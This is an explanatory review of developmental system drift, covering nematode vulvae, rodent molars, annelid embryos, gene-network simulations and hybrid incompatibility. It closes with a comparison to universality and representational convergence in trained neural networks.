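### Does a one-way trend rule out chance?

Kiontke and colleagues wanted to know whether this drift was random. They reasoned that an unconstrained character should move among many states and often return to earlier ones. If selection or something else constrains the character, lineages should keep changing in the same direction or not change at all, and rarely reverse. The table shows how some of the characters evolved.

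| Character | Changes in one direction | Changes back |
|---|---|---|
| Number of ovaries | 6 losses of the rear ovary | 0 |
| Final divisions of three types of vulval cell | 15 losses | 0 |
| Movement of precursor cells towards the tail | 3 gains | 0 |
| Number of cells competent to form a vulva | 5 reductions | 1 |
| First division of the gonad precursors | 4 shifts to an earlier larval stage | 1 |
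| Source of the first signal | 2 shifts from several gonad cells to the anchor cell | 2 |

Only two characters clearly fitted the random pattern. One was the source of the first signal, leaving aside the two lineages that stopped needing the gonad. The other was how often P4.p and P8.p divide, which changed 11 times among six patterns. These cells normally join a layer of skin that already has many nuclei, so a few more or fewer probably make little difference to the worm. The division of P3.p may also be random. The team judged 12 other characters to be biased and concluded that selection, or constraints on which variants can arise, governs most developmental system drift in the vulva.

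The data show that the vulva changes more easily in some directions than in others, but they are weaker evidence that chance plays only a small part. Kiontke and colleagues call evolution "deterministic" whenever selection or constraint biases it, even if chance decides which mutations occur and which of them spread. They include a bias in the variation that mutation supplies among the possible constraints. Suppose that many mutations can stop a cell from dividing but very few can make it divide again. If worms with and without the division survive equally well, losses will accumulate through mutation and genetic drift alone, and the tree will show a one-way trend even though each loss was a matter of luck. Something like this may explain why the number of rings that make up the vulva has tended to fall. Kiontke and colleagues suggest that the fall reflects the irreversible loss of cell divisions,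 and that a vulva with fewer rings may have no advantage.

Lopsided counts can also appear when loss and regain are equally likely, because a lineage can't regain an ovary until it has lost one. Suppose worms had two ovaries along four-fifths of the total length of the tree. Equal rates of loss and regain would produce about four losses for every regain, and the probability that six changes were all losses would be 0.8⁶, or 26%, so six losses would be weak evidence of a bias. For 15 losses of cell divisions, under the same assumption, the probability would be 0.8¹⁵, or about 3.5%, so this trend is harder to explain without a bias. The four-fifths is only an illustration, and a proper test would need to estimate it from the tree. Kiontke and colleagues tried statistical tests on the characters with two states but found them unreliable.

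Five of the 12 biased characters are features that stayed the same or changed only once, such as the origin of the vulva from P5.p, P6.p and P7.p. The genes of these worms have diverged a great deal, so constancy despite this divergence is good evidence that selection protects parts of the organ. But this selection can't explain the changes elsewhere. Some characters in the survey also depend on others. For example, the researchers predicted the number of rings from the pattern of cell divisions, so one lost division can count as a change in several characters.

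The survey's best evidence for positive selection comes from the competence group, the set of cells able to form a vulva, which shrank in several lineages by different means. In *C. briggsae*, the cell P3.p fuses early with the skin, while in the relatives of *P. pacificus* the unneeded cells die. Kiontke and colleagues argue that when lineages reach the same result by different mechanisms, selection probably favoured the result. That is reasonable, but a seldom-needed ability could also decay in several ways without selection for its loss. They accept that comparing species cannot separate selection from other constraints, and they propose measuring directly which variants random mutation produces.

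### Selection on a neighbouring organ

Selection can also alter the development of a trait without acting on that trait. Sémon, Mouginot and colleagues found this in the molars of mice and hamsters (*Comparative transcriptomics in serial organs uncovers early and pan-organ developmental changes*, 2025). The ancestors of mice gained two extra cusps on their upper molars between 18 and 12 million years ago, probably as they adapted to a new diet, while hamsters kept the old arrangement. The lower molars changed much less and kept the same number of cusps, so the researchers had planned to use them as a control.

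The researchers measured gene activity in whole developing teeth and fitted a curve over time for each gene. The curves differed between the two species for 17.5% of genes in the upper molars and 21.4% in the lower molars. The average distance between the curves, however, was greater in the upper molars. Since which molar differed more depends on the measure, the safer conclusion is the one in the researchers' summary, that the lower molar's development evolved as much as the upper molar's despite its more stable shape.

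Of the 6,115 genes whose activity over time differed between species or between teeth, 74% had changed in parallel in the upper and lower molars. Some of these shared changes should favour extra cusps. In both mouse molars, for example, the signals that stop new cusps from forming near existing ones come from smaller areas. The lower molar does not seem to have passed the threshold at which extra cusps appear, but the upper molar also changed in other ways, including having a larger proportion of mesenchyme, the inner tissue. Sémon and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed data from bats, whose forelimbs became wings while their hindlimbs changed far less. The activity of 2,677 genes differed between bat and mouse in the same way in both limbs, and only 714 genes differed between both species and limbs.

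On this account, mutations that helped reshape one organ also changed how its counterpart develops. Sémon and colleagues say the word "drift" may be a little confusing, because at least part of the change was not random. They have not yet identified the mutations. The lower molar also changed slightly in shape, and mice and hamsters have teeth of different sizes, so some of the difference in gene activity is not drift.

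In annelids, or segmented worms, the related change was in how the egg divides. The ancestral annelid egg divided into equal cells, and signals between cells later determined which of them would organise the body. Several lineages independently switched to unequal divisions, in which material the mother placed in the egg determines the organising cells early. Carrillo-Baltodano, Haillot and colleagues (2026), in *Developmental system drift in dorsoventral patterning*, studied how the back and belly become distinct in four annelids. In *Owenia fusiformis*, which has equal divisions, the relay protein ERK1/2 switches on the signal BMP on the future back of the embryo. When the researchers blocked BMP for two hours, 77% of the larvae lacked the sac of bristles that normally forms on the back. When they added BMP, 86% became almost radially symmetrical, with several bristle sacs around the body.

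The annelids with unequal divisions studied so far have lost the chain from ERK1/2 to BMP, but its replacement differs between species. *Platynereis dumerilii* uses BMP mainly in the head, while *Capitella teleta* and *Chaetopterus pergamentaceus* rely on a different signal, Activin/Nodal. Carrillo-Baltodano and colleagues suggest that the switch to unequal divisions may have caused the drift. With so few species, the evidence is still only a correlation, but the explanation is plausible because an embryo that settles its axes early may no longer need the old chain. If they are right, the loss of the chain could be partly predicted from the switch to unequal divisions, but not which mechanism would replace it.

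### Differences in gene activity

The annelid team manipulated the signals they were comparing, but many surveys only measure gene activity. Measuring activity is practical for thousands of genes at once, but it is more prone to error.

The segmentation clock of vertebrates is a good example. Embryos form the precursors of their vertebrae one after another, in a tissue where waves of gene activity sweep from the tail end towards the head. *Species-specific roles of the Notch ligands, receptors, and targets* reports that in the chick one wave passes every 90 minutes, the time the embryo takes to form one segment. Researchers searched the genomes of mouse, chicken and zebrafish for genes that switch on and off with the clock, and estimated that each species has 40 to 100. Most belong to the Notch, Wnt and FGF signalling pathways. Yet the review *The vertebrate Embryo Clock* notes that only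 two of these genes, the counterparts of *Hes1* and *Hes5*, were common to all three animals.

Some of this disagreement is noise. When the researchers ran the same mouse samples on two versions of a gene chip, they got lists of 322 and 764 candidate genes, with only 64 in common. Lists from two species would therefore differ considerably even if the species had identical clocks. More sensitive tests confirmed that some differences are real. For instance, the gene *Dact1* cycles in the mouse but not in the chicken, and the gene *T* does the reverse.

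Even a real difference in which genes cycle may leave the mechanism largely unchanged. If a protein complex needs several parts and one of them is available only at intervals, the complex will form only at intervals, whichever part it is. Two species could therefore have different cycling genes but the same rhythm, produced in the same way. The timing of gene activity may also persist when the genes vary. *Comparison between Timelines of Transcriptional Regulation in Mammals, Birds, and Teleost Fish* (Fongang and Kudlicki, 2016) reports notable similarities in timing between chicken and zebrafish, despite differences in which genes the clock regulates.

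*Developmental system drift and modular gene regulatory networks shape gastrulation in Acropora* (Ossa-Gómez, Rodríguez-Cabal and Reyes-Bermúdez, 2025) shows how difficult it is to compare two species fairly. The corals *Acropora digitifera* and *Acropora tenuis* separated about 50 million years ago, but their embryos look alike during gastrulation, when the layers of the body form. The team counted 18,497 genes whose activity changed between stages in *A. digitifera* and 9,486 in *A. tenuis*, and concluded that the two species use different programmes of gene activity. They warn, however, that they sequenced more genetic material from *A. digitifera* (about 30.5 million sequences against 22.9 million), so they could detect more of its rarer transcripts. Their 2012 sequencing also produced only short reads, and they did not map where in the embryo each gene was active.

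In their data, genes for moving cilia, the tiny hairs with which larvae swim, become more active after gastrulation in *A. digitifera* but during it in *A. tenuis*, and several other groups of genes show the same shift. *A. tenuis* may really activate these genes earlier, or its embryos may have been slightly older when the team collected them. The gastrula stage lasts about 14 hours, so both explanations are possible.

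Whole-tissue measurements can also make a difference in tissue proportions look like a difference in gene regulation. The mouse's upper molar contains proportionally more mesenchyme than its lower molar, so a gene that is mainly active in mesenchyme will seem more active in the upper molar, even if each tissue regulates it the same way in both teeth. Sémon and colleagues used genes specific to each tissue to estimate the proportions, and they treat the shift in proportions as a developmental change in its own right.

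The problem also appears at an earlier step, when transcription factors bind to DNA. In *Tissue-specific transcriptional regulation has diverged significantly between human and mouse*, Odom, Dowell and colleagues mapped where four of these proteins bind in liver cells, near 4,000 pairs of matching human and mouse genes. The proteins do the same job in both species, yet 41% to 89% of the binding events, depending on the protein, seemed to occur in only one species. Where a protein did bind near the same gene in both, about two-thirds of the binding sites did not align.

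Many of the differences in these figures are probably drift in the DNA, but they don't show that humans and mice regulate their liver genes by different mechanisms. *Decoupling of evolutionary changes in transcription factor binding and gene expression* compared three liver transcription factors across four closely related mouse species and used knockout mice to find the genes that needed each factor. How strongly a factor attached near a gene was a poor guide to how active the gene was, and much of the attachment may have no function. *The Th1 cell regulatory circuitry is largely conserved between human and mouse* reports that, in a type of immune cell, the transcription factor T-bet targets mostly the same genes in humans and mice. Where one species lacks a particular binding site, it usually has another near the same gene, and the gene stays active. A survey that counts sites will therefore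 find much more drift than one that counts target genes.

Wotton, Jiménez-Guri and colleagues (2015), in *Quantitative system drift compensates for altered maternal inputs*, got further with the gap genes of flies because they followed observation with perturbation. In the scuttle fly *Megaselia abdita*, the messenger RNA of *bicoid*, which the mother places at the front of the egg, extends about twice as far back as it does in the fruit fly. Unlike a fruit fly mother, the scuttle fly mother supplies no *caudal* RNA. The team measured gap gene activity in 367 scuttle fly embryos at intervals as short as seven minutes. The gap genes switch on further towards the tail than in the fruit fly. The rear bands of gap gene activity start moving forward later, but they move faster and catch up by the time gastrulation begins.

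These measurements could not show whether the network had new connections or only changes in the strength of the old ones. Wotton and colleagues therefore used RNA interference to reduce the activity of the gap genes one at a time and recorded the effect on the others. The same genes repress one another in both flies, but the strength of the repression has changed, and this change compensates for the mother's different contribution.

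### Why the frequency of drift is unknown

Averaging these percentages into a rate of drift would be a mistake, because the studies measured different things and compared species that had been separate for very different lengths of time. Odom and colleagues counted attachments to DNA, Sémon and colleagues counted genes with altered activity, and Kiontke and colleagues counted changes in the behaviour of cells. The amount of change also varies within a single gene network. Colgan, Leanza and colleagues (2019), in *Variable levels of drift in tunicate cardiopharyngeal gene regulatory elements*, compared heart development in two sea squirts that separated about 270 million years ago. Most of the control regions they examined had been extensively rearranged, but the one for *FoxF* had kept the number, order and spacing of its main binding sites. Neither a gene's function nor its position in the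 network clearly predicted how much its control region had changed.

Biologists also did not choose these cases at random. Kiontke and colleagues picked the vulva partly because it was already a leading example of drift, and Wotton and colleagues picked two flies whose mothers were known to supply different signals. A conserved organ makes a more interesting paper if its mechanism has changed, and researchers who find that the mechanism is conserved too may never mention drift. Reviews that collect papers on drift will therefore make it look more common than it is.

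The choice of species can mislead in either direction. Before Carrillo-Baltodano and colleagues studied annelids with equal divisions, researchers had tested BMP only in annelids with the unequal divisions that evolved later, and had found no role for it in separating back from belly. A biologist could easily have mistaken this exception for the rule. Drift can also go unnoticed, as it would have with the sea squirt gene *Dmbx* if nobody had tried the transplants.

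Specialists therefore still disagree about how common drift is. McColgan and DiFrisco, who suspect that it is widespread, suggest using existing data and models to estimate its frequency. Van der Jagt, Oud and Vroomans write in *Ubiquitous systems drift in the evolution of development* that its extent in complex developmental systems is debated. To estimate the frequency directly, researchers would have to choose conserved traits and pairs of species before knowing anything about the mechanisms, apply the same perturbations to both species in each pair, and publish even the cases in which they found no drift. The RNA interference screen of *C. elegans* and *C. briggsae* came closest to this for genes, but it covered only one pair of species.

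## Models and simulations of rewiring under a constant function

Surveys of living species show where lineages ended up, but the steps in between are lost. In a computer model, researchers can record every ancestor, check that its trait still worked, and see which part of the gene network changed first.

### The neutral and compensatory routes

McColgan and DiFrisco distinguish two routes to developmental system drift. In the neutral route, a robust network tolerates mutations, which then spread by chance. In the compensatory route, selection on one trait damages another, and later mutations repair the damage.

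An invented example shows how the neutral route works. Suppose a target gene switches on when it receives a total input of at least 1, and any surplus does no harm. In the ancestor, protein A binds the target's control region and supplies an input of 1. In one descendant lineage, a mutation creates a binding site for another protein, B, which also supplies 1. Another mutation later destroys the binding site for A, although the animal still makes A for other purposes. The sister lineage keeps the ancestral arrangement.

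| Stage | Input from A | Input from B | Total | Target | Target if A is knocked out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor, and sister lineage today | 1 | 0 | 1 | On | Off |
| After the gain of B | 1 | 1 | 2 | On | On |
| After the loss of A's site | 0 | 1 | 1 | On | On |

The target stays on throughout, so selection does not act against either mutation. But knocking out A now switches the target off in the sister lineage and leaves it on in the rewired one, while knocking out B does the reverse. At the middle stage, neither knockout affects the target.

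The order of the two mutations matters. If A's site had been lost first, the input would have dropped to 0 and selection would have removed the mutation. Once both activators are in place, losing B is as harmless as losing A, so many lineages that gain a second activator will drift back to their original state. The example also assumes that a surplus is harmless. In real animals this is true only up to a point, as the fourfold limit on *lin-3* activity in *C. elegans* shows.

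A small change to the example illustrates the compensatory route. Suppose instead that the target works well only with an input between 1 and 1.5, and that A also activates a pigment gene. Selection favours darker animals, so a mutation that doubles A's strength spreads, even though the target now receives 2 and works badly. Selection then favours a further mutation that lets a repressor subtract 1 from the target's input, restoring the total to 1. The lineage now depends on a repressor that plays no part in the sister lineage. Here the repair follows the damage, whereas the neutral route needs a spare in place before anything is lost.

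According to McColgan and DiFrisco, simulations suggest that the compensatory route can be much faster than neutral drift. They expect neutral drift to be faster in small populations, where selection is too weak to remove slightly harmful mutations. Comparisons of living species seldom show which route a lineage took. Whether a change is neutral can also depend on the level considered. In the scuttle fly, as Wotton and colleagues point out, changes in how strongly the gap genes repress one another are not neutral for the individual control regions but can be neutral for the network as a whole.

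### Twenty simulated plant populations

*System drift in the evolution of plant meristem development* (Van der Jagt, Oud and Vroomans, 2026) describes the most detailed simulation of drift so far. It models the growing tip of a shoot, whose stem cells produce everything the plant has above ground. Each simulated plant has a genome of genes and binding sites that determine a network of 14 regulatory proteins. The network runs in a sheet of 130 cells, with some noise in gene activity. A few proteins can spread through the tissue or influence neighbouring cells.

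Selection depends on only two of the 14 proteins. One should appear at the very tip and the other just below it, with a slight overlap between the two regions. Each plant receives a score from 0 to 100 for how well it matches this pattern, and plants with higher scores leave more offspring. The offspring inherit the genome with occasional mutations, which can duplicate or delete a gene, add or remove a binding site, or turn an activating site into a repressing one.

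The team ran 20 populations of 1,000 plants for 50,000 generations, and 15 of them reached a score of at least 75. In those 15, they traced the line of ancestors and recorded how long each regulatory link had lasted. Most links lasted from a few hundred to a few thousand generations, much as they did in a control population that reproduced at random. A small group lasted more than 5,000 generations. These links appeared as the scores rose, which suggests that selection was preserving them. The 5,000-generation cutoff is a little low, since the longest-lived link in the control lasted 7,100 generations.

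To test whether even these links could disappear, the researchers made five copies of each of the eight highest-scoring populations and let the copies evolve separately for another 50,000 generations. They excluded two of the eight families because their scores were still rising, which left 30 populations with essentially flat scores. The full networks of these populations soon diverged from the common ancestor, probably through changes in parts that did nothing. The long-lasting links also diverged, but more slowly.

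The divergence between two networks is the number of links found in only one of them, divided by the total number of links in both. If each network has ten links and they share eight, the divergence is 4/20, or 0.2. Van der Jagt and colleagues calculated this separately for activating and repressing links and averaged the results. The measure ignores the strength of links, so it detects only qualitative drift, not quantitative drift.

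The researchers followed one replacement closely. In the ancestor of one family, gene 0 activated gene 8. To measure how much this link mattered in each generation, they removed it, ran the plant's development 500 times and calculated the average share of its score that the plant lost. For the first 60,000 generations, the loss was large in both lineages they compared. Then, in one lineage, gene 5 also began to activate gene 8. The link from gene 0 became less important there and later disappeared from the genome without a significant loss of fitness, while the other lineage kept it. These steps match the A and B example, but they evolved in the simulation without being programmed into it.

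Other copies of the same population evolved differently. Two of the five still relied on gene 0 to activate gene 8, two relied on gene 1 and the last on gene 5. The regulation of gene 3, however, was the same in all five. These comparisons use pruned networks, from which the team had deleted links one at a time until any further deletion would have lost more than five points. Pruning weakens the comparison because it removes one of two redundant links more or less arbitrarily, so two plants with the same pair could end up looking different. The history of the link from gene 0 is better evidence, because there the link itself disappeared.

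A replacement also doesn't have to be active in all the same cells as the gene it replaces. When gene 8 took over from gene 4 in activating one of the two selected genes, its activity pattern differed from gene 4's, but both were active around the centre of the tissue, where the activation was needed. Surprisingly, the rewiring of long-lasting links involved duplicated genes no more often than other rewiring did, even though duplicates seem an obvious source of replacements.

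Van der Jagt and colleagues also checked whether the networks diverged because selection indirectly favoured plants that coped better with noise. The networks still diverged in simulations without noise. Reducing the number of proteins free of direct selection from 12 to 6 did not stop the divergence either.

Finally, they looked for the same pattern in six real species of flowering plant, using conserved stretches of DNA near genes as a stand-in for binding sites. Around the *SEPALLATA* genes, which help to specify the organs of a flower, they found 1,658 such stretches. Only three were present in all six species, and 104 were missing from *Capsella rubella* but present in the other three cabbage-family species studied. The activity patterns of gene pairs with no conserved stretch in common ranged from very different to very similar.

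This fits the simulation but is a weak test of it. A conserved stretch isn't necessarily a binding site, and the activity data come from whole organs. Some of the pairs are duplicated genes rather than the same gene in two species. According to the paper's abstract, changes in conserved stretches do not correlate with changes in gene activity. That is too strong, because pairs that shared some of them rarely differed much in activity.

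### Whether complex traits have room to drift

Not everyone expects a complex trait to drift this freely. Two genotypes are neighbours if a single mutation separates them, and neutral neighbours if they also produce the same trait. A lineage on the neutral route moves from one neutral neighbour to the next. If most mutations disrupt a complex trait, the genotypes that produce it will have few neutral neighbours, and a lineage may be confined to a small, isolated set of them.

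Hagolani, Zimm and colleagues (2021) provide the main support for this view in *On the evolution and development of morphological complexity*. In their simulations, the more complex a body form was, the less likely a mutation was to make it more complex. They attribute this to how genes must be wired to build forms that are both complex and robust. Van der Jagt and colleagues add that complex forms were rare in that model and that mutations often simplified them, which led to the conclusion that neutral paths might be shorter for complex traits. Renske Vroomans is an author of both papers, so this isn't a dispute between opposing groups of researchers.

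Much simpler networks give a second reason for doubt. Cotterell and Sharpe studied three-gene networks that produce a stripe of gene activity, and found that the working networks fell into a few disconnected clusters, each with its own mechanism. A lineage could then drift within a cluster, changing the details of its mechanism, but could not cross to another. Munteanu and Solé (2008), in *Neutrality and Robustness in Evo-Devo*, searched a small network model exhaustively and found many distinct ways to produce lateral inhibition, in which a cell stops its neighbours from taking the same fate. However, a lineage can move between these alternatives only if it keeps the trait at every step.

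In reply, van der Jagt and colleagues point out that some mutations were also severely harmful in their own model. Most had little effect, but a smaller group reduced the score almost to zero, and few fell in between. The lineages still drifted because they had many generations in which to find the harmless changes. About a quarter of the offspring of one highly fit plant carried a mutation. At that rate, a population of 1,000 produces around 250 mutants per generation, or more than 12 million in 50,000 generations. Even if only one mutation in a thousand were harmless, the population would get over 12,000 of them. A shortage of neutral neighbours therefore slows drift, which stops only when a genotype is isolated.

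Complex body forms may still be isolated. The plant model scores the position of two proteins in a tissue that never changes shape. When genes also move and reshape cells, a change in one place may be more likely to affect the rest of the body. Van der Jagt and colleagues suggest running models that include these cell movements and shape changes for much longer to see how far lineages can drift.

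Assumptions about regulation also affect whether networks drift in a model. In a 2007 model by Johnson and Porter, networks drifted when selection pushed a trait in one direction but not when it held the trait still, so they drifted by the compensatory route but not the neutral one. Van der Jagt and colleagues trace the difference to how flexible regulation is in each model. In theirs, several proteins can regulate one gene and one protein can regulate several genes, so spare links arise easily. Johnson and Porter's model did not allow this. Real control regions are closer to the newer model on this point.

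### One vulva network with different settings

The plant simulation gains and loses links. In *Quantitative variation in autocrine signaling and pathway crosstalk*, Hoyos and colleagues (2011) asked how much drift could occur if the links stayed fixed and only their strengths changed. They modeled the six vulval precursor cells of *Caenorhabditis* worms with differential equations for the EGF and Notch pathways, and varied the model's parameters.

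Biologists had proposed two seemingly conflicting explanations for the 2°-1°-2° pattern. In one, sequential induction, P6.p becomes primary and then signals its neighbours through Notch to become secondary. In the other, the EGF signal acts as a morphogen, a molecule whose concentration determines a cell's fate. P6.p receives a high dose and becomes primary, while its neighbours receive a moderate dose and become secondary.

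Hoyos and colleagues found that a single network can form the pattern by sequential induction or by the morphogen route, depending on its parameter values. The two routes can also act together, or each can be sufficient alone. The key component is a feedback loop in which a cell releases Delta proteins that activate its own Notch receptors, so the cell can take the secondary fate without a signal from a primary neighbour. Biologists had treated the two routes as different mechanisms, but they may be the same mechanism with different parameter values.

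Different settings of the model also reproduced the results of experiments on *C. elegans*, *C. briggsae*, *C. remanei* and *C. brenneri*. The model then predicted further differences between species, such as how a precursor cell would behave in isolation and where Notch would be active. The researchers' experiments supported these predictions, which is stronger evidence for the model than a good fit to existing data. The model also gives a reason for caution in interpreting the cryptic differences among these worms. When the same disturbance leads to different cell fates in two species, the cause may be a change in the strengths of connections that both species still have.

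The fixed network limits what the model can explain. Changing the strength of its EGF and Notch links could not reproduce vulva development in *Pristionchus pacificus*, which relies on Wnt. *A Computational Model Recapitulates Species-specific Differences in a Conserved Signaling Network*, by Dawes, Wu and colleagues, describes a later model of *C. elegans* and *C. briggsae* that includes Wnt. Its network is based on *C. elegans* data and assumes that the proteins work in a similar way in *C. briggsae*. This assumption is reasonable for such conserved proteins, but it means the model can't show that an interaction has changed.

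Other networks could produce the same pattern. In *An Atlas of Network Topologies Reveals Design Principles*, Ping and Tang (2015) searched for every arrangement of links that could do so under a range of conditions. Besides the two known strategies, they found a third, in which neighbouring cells prevent each other from taking the secondary fate. No earlier study of the vulva had reported this strategy, and the search does not show whether any worm uses it.

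### Why hybrids of two working systems can fail

When two lineages that have rewired the same trait interbreed, drift should affect their descendants. In the A and B example, suppose that the rewired lineage no longer needs A for anything and loses the gene for it. If one working copy of each gene is enough, first-generation hybrids are healthy, because they inherit A from the sister lineage and a B-activated target from the rewired one. When these hybrids breed with each other, a quarter of their young inherit no working copy of A. Independently, a quarter inherit only targets that need A. One in sixteen therefore has a target that nothing can switch on, although all four of its grandparents were healthy.

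Schiffman and Ralph (2021), in *System drift and speciation*, give a general mathematical account of such failures. They describe a gene network by two equations:

dκ(t)/dt = Aκ(t) + Bu(t)

φ(t) = Cκ(t)

The list κ(t) gives the concentrations of *n* molecules at time *t*, measured as departures from their starting values. The list u(t) contains signals from outside the network, and φ(t) contains the outputs that selection acts on. A, B and C are now tables of numbers (matrices), unrelated to the activators above. The entry in row *i* and column *j* of A gives the effect of molecule *j* on molecule *i*, positive for activation and negative for repression. B determines how the outside signals affect each molecule, and C determines how the molecules contribute to the output. Schiffman and Ralph call φ the phenotype and κ the "kryptotype", because it is hidden from selection.

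The response of a network to a single brief pulse of input is

h(t) = C exp(At) B,

where exp(At) describes how the network carries a disturbance forward through time. Two networks with the same h(t) give the same output for every possible input, however different they are inside. Given one network, it is easy to generate others. For any invertible matrix V, replacing A, B and C with VAV⁻¹, VB and CV⁻¹ leaves h(t) unchanged, because each V cancels with a V⁻¹. Mathematicians usually treat this as a change of coordinates, merely another way to describe the same object. In a cell, however, each number in κ is the concentration of a particular molecule, so changing the matrices means physically rewiring the network.

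The number of independent ways to do this grows with the square of the number of molecules. A network with more parts than its task requires has still more freedom, because parts that either do not respond to the input or do not affect the output can change at will. (Neural networks, too, can often change their weights while their loss stays constant, though Schiffman and Ralph do not discuss them.)

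Their main example is a two-gene network that oscillates, as the genes behind a daily rhythm might. The output is the activity of gene 1, and a pulse of input raises both genes by 1. The table shows two versions of the network and their hybrid, assuming that a hybrid's coefficients are the averages of its parents' coefficients.

| | Effect of gene 2 on gene 1 | Effect of gene 1 on gene 2 | Effect of gene 1 on itself | Effect of gene 2 on itself | Output after a pulse |
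|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First parent | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | sin t + cos t |
| Second parent | −1 | +5 | +2 | −2 | sin t + cos t |
| Hybrid | 0 | +2 | +1 | −1 | eᵗ |

The parents have identical outputs, but gene 2 activates gene 1 in the first and represses it in the second. In the hybrid these effects cancel, so gene 1 no longer responds to gene 2. It still activates itself, so its activity grows without limit. After one full cycle both parents are back at 1, while the hybrid has reached about 535.

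The equations also show that knocking out gene 2 would distinguish the two parent networks, which no experiment on inputs and outputs alone could do. Without gene 2, the first parent's output stays at 1 after a pulse, while the second's grows as e²ᵗ.

These two parents are an extreme case, and Schiffman and Ralph say that real populations would probably differ less. To get from one parent to the other by small steps, the effect of gene 2 on gene 1 would have to pass from +1 through 0 to −1, and a two-gene network can't oscillate when that effect is 0. A redundant third gene makes the change possible by carrying part of the signal during the transition, as in the A and B example.

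Schiffman and Ralph therefore also crossed parents whose coefficients differed by about 0.5%, 5% and 25%. The hybrids' errors grew with the difference and were much larger in the second generation than in the first. This is because the networks that work form a curved surface in the space of all possible coefficients. A first-generation hybrid is at the midpoint of a straight line between two points on that surface, so if the parents are close together, the hybrid is very close to the surface. A second-generation hybrid can take some coefficients wholly from one parental type and the rest from the other, which may place it well off the surface. For small differences, halving the distance between the parents cuts the error to about a quarter in the first generation, but only to about half in the second.

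The same reasoning explains Haldane's rule, which states that when only one sex of a hybrid is sterile or fails to survive, it is usually the sex with two different sex chromosomes, the male in mammals and fruit flies. A male has a single X chromosome, so he takes the coefficients on it from his mother instead of averaging two copies. A first-generation male hybrid therefore resembles a second-generation hybrid.

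It is less clear how quickly such failures build up. Schiffman and Ralph estimate that drift alone could make hybrids substantially less fit within some multiple of Nₑ generations, where Nₑ is roughly the number of breeding individuals. The estimate assumes that regulatory coefficients vary by at least a few per cent within a population, a figure they infer from indirect measurements. Earlier simulations they cite produced new species quickly under directional selection but gave only equivocal support for speciation by neutral drift. Laboratory populations mostly remained able to interbreed after researchers severely reduced their size.

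The simulation in *Biophysics and population size constrains speciation in an evolutionary model* produced incompatible hybrids while selection held the trait constant. In the model, selection pushes a population towards fitter phenotypes, while genetic drift pushes it towards phenotypes that more gene sequences can produce. The balance between the two in the common ancestor controls how fast incompatibilities later grow. The model predicts that traits under weaker selection will generally cause the first incompatibilities.

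Real gene networks are not linear. A cell can make only so much of a protein, so a hybrid's output could not grow indefinitely. Schiffman and Ralph respond that most nonlinear systems are almost linear over small ranges, so their qualitative results may still apply. This seems reasonable for closely related parents, though nobody has yet shown it for a measured gene network.

### From simulated lineages to real ones

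A simulation can show that a process is possible under the simulation's assumptions, and in what order the steps occur. The plant study gives the complete history of a link that was not permanent, even though it had lasted for thousands of generations and removing it ruined the plant. Before the study, it was reasonable to think that such a link was permanent. The study also includes a control that no biologist could obtain from nature, a population that evolved without selection on the trait.

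The simulation cannot show how often real lineages do the same. Van der Jagt and colleagues conclude that drift "is pervasive in the evolution of complex developmental systems", but its frequency in their model depends on numbers they chose. With a lower mutation rate, fewer mutations would arise in 5,000 generations. Slightly harmful changes also spread more easily in a population as small as 1,000. Most importantly, 12 of the 14 proteins serve only to help place the other two, whereas a real regulatory protein often acts in several organs, and its role in any one of them may prevent it from changing.

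Many models may fit the data from a real species. *Practical indistinguishability in a gene regulatory network inference problem, a case study* (2025) examines this problem in *P. pacificus*, which can develop either the mouth of a predator or that of a bacteria-eater. The researchers fitted 13,824 networks to measurements of gene activity under three experimental conditions. They then looked for sets of models with shared regulatory features to see which features the data supported. A single network that fits the data, like the one in the vulva model, is therefore a candidate for the mechanism and needs further tests. Drift makes the problem worse because two related species may have different networks from the set that fits the data.

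Laboratory work has begun to test these models. *Environment-dependent epistasis increases phenotypic diversity in gene regulatory networks* describes experiments in which researchers mutated and recombined synthetic gene networks to see how the pattern of gene activity responded. The results confirmed the models' prediction that such networks are susceptible to drift. Because researchers designed these networks, the experiments provide evidence about what gene networks can do but do not establish what happened in any particular lineage.

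## Networks trained separately on the same task

In the plant simulation, populations diverged from a common ancestor that already had a working trait. Two neural networks trained from different random weights have no such ancestor, so any mechanism they share must have arisen separately in each. Researchers who explain one network still tend to expect the explanation to fit others trained in the same way, and several groups have tested how well it does.

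### The universality hypothesis

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, proposed that similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks, a claim they called universality. A feature is a property of the input detected by one neuron or a combination of neurons in the same layer. Their main example is a family of neurons in image classifiers, each of which responds to curves at a different angle.

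Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in four classifiers with different architectures (arrangements of layers and connections). All four networks also contained neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, which helps to find the edges of objects. The researchers called this evidence anecdotal. Two neurons can respond to the same pictures while detecting different things, such as fur and dogs' bodies. To show that circuits are universal, researchers would have to identify the same features in several layers of several networks, and then show that the same pattern of weights connects them.

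The essay also considers how research would depend on whether the hypothesis is true. If it were true in the strongest sense, researchers could catalogue features once, in something like a periodic table. If it were mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few important models. Olah and colleagues compare this to a world in which every animal species had an unrelated anatomy, where biologists might study only humans and a few domestic animals. They also allow for a middle case, in which "some lessons transfer between models but others need to be learned from scratch".

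Drift suggests that networks could share features but build them with different circuits. This would be one form of the intermediate case, although the essay does not mention it. The hypothesis covers both features and circuits, but finding the same detector in four networks is evidence only about features.

### Do better models represent the world alike?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that as networks improve, their representations (the lists of numbers they compute internally for each input) become more alike, even when the networks learn from different kinds of data. They propose that these representations are converging toward a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, with images and text as shadows of a single world.

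The units of a network are numbered arbitrarily, so Huh and colleagues compare networks by which inputs each one represents as similar. They find each input's nearest neighbours in two networks and calculate the average share of neighbours that the two have in common. Among 78 image models, those that did well on a wide range of tests shared more neighbours with one another than weak models did. They also compared vision models with language models, using Wikipedia images and their captions, and found that better language models shared more neighbours with vision models. The score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they left open whether the gap was noise or a real difference.

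Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that size alone can make networks look more alike. Some similarity measures compare the whole pattern of distances among inputs, and their scores rise with the number of values in each representation even when the data are unrelated. In the comparison of vision and language models, a representation could contain eight times as many values as there were inputs. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs that could score high by chance.

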